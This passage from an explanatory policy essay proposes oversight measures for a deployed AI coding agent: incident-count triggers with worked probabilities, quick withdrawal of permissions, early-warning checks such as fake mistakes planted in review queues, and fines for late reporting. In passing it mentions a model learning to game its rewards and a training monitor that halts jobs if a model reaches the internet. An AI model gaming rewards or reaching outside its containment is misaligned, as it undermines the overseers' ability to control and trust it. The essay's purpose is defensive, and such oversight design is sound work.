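For the coding agent, the trigger could be at least 6 incidents in a month while the approved scope is a million hours. If the true monthly average is still 2, chance would set off the trigger about once in five years. If growth has raised the average to 6, the trigger has a 55 percent chance of going off in any given month, and if the average is 12, a 98 percent chance. A few unnecessary reversals seem acceptable in return for catching the worst case almost at once.

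A partial return may be quicker. Withdrawing the broader permissions would reduce incidents from 12 a month to 6. Cutting use back to a million hours but leaving the permissions in place would reduce them to 4. Cutting use prevents more incidents, but customers may need weeks to do it, while the company can withdraw permissions in minutes. The company should withdraw the permissions first, stop signing up customers, and then reduce the hours.

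Developers already have some ways to stop or reverse training when they detect a problem. OpenAI's monitoring automatically stops a training job if it detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In February, Anthropic noticed a model learning to game its rewards, discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. Restoring an earlier list of permissions should be no harder.

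Early warning signs, as well as incidents, should trigger required responses, because the first incident could be a catastrophe. If engineers start to miss most of the fake mistakes planted in their review queue, the agent should lose its permission to work overnight until they catch them again. If the company has cut its backups since it installed the monitor, it should have to restore them before it expands its use of the agent.

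The company should be fined for reporting late or leaving out incidents. It shouldn't be fined merely for reporting a high reading, because that would give it a reason to stop looking. An outside verifier should hold a copy of the original records.
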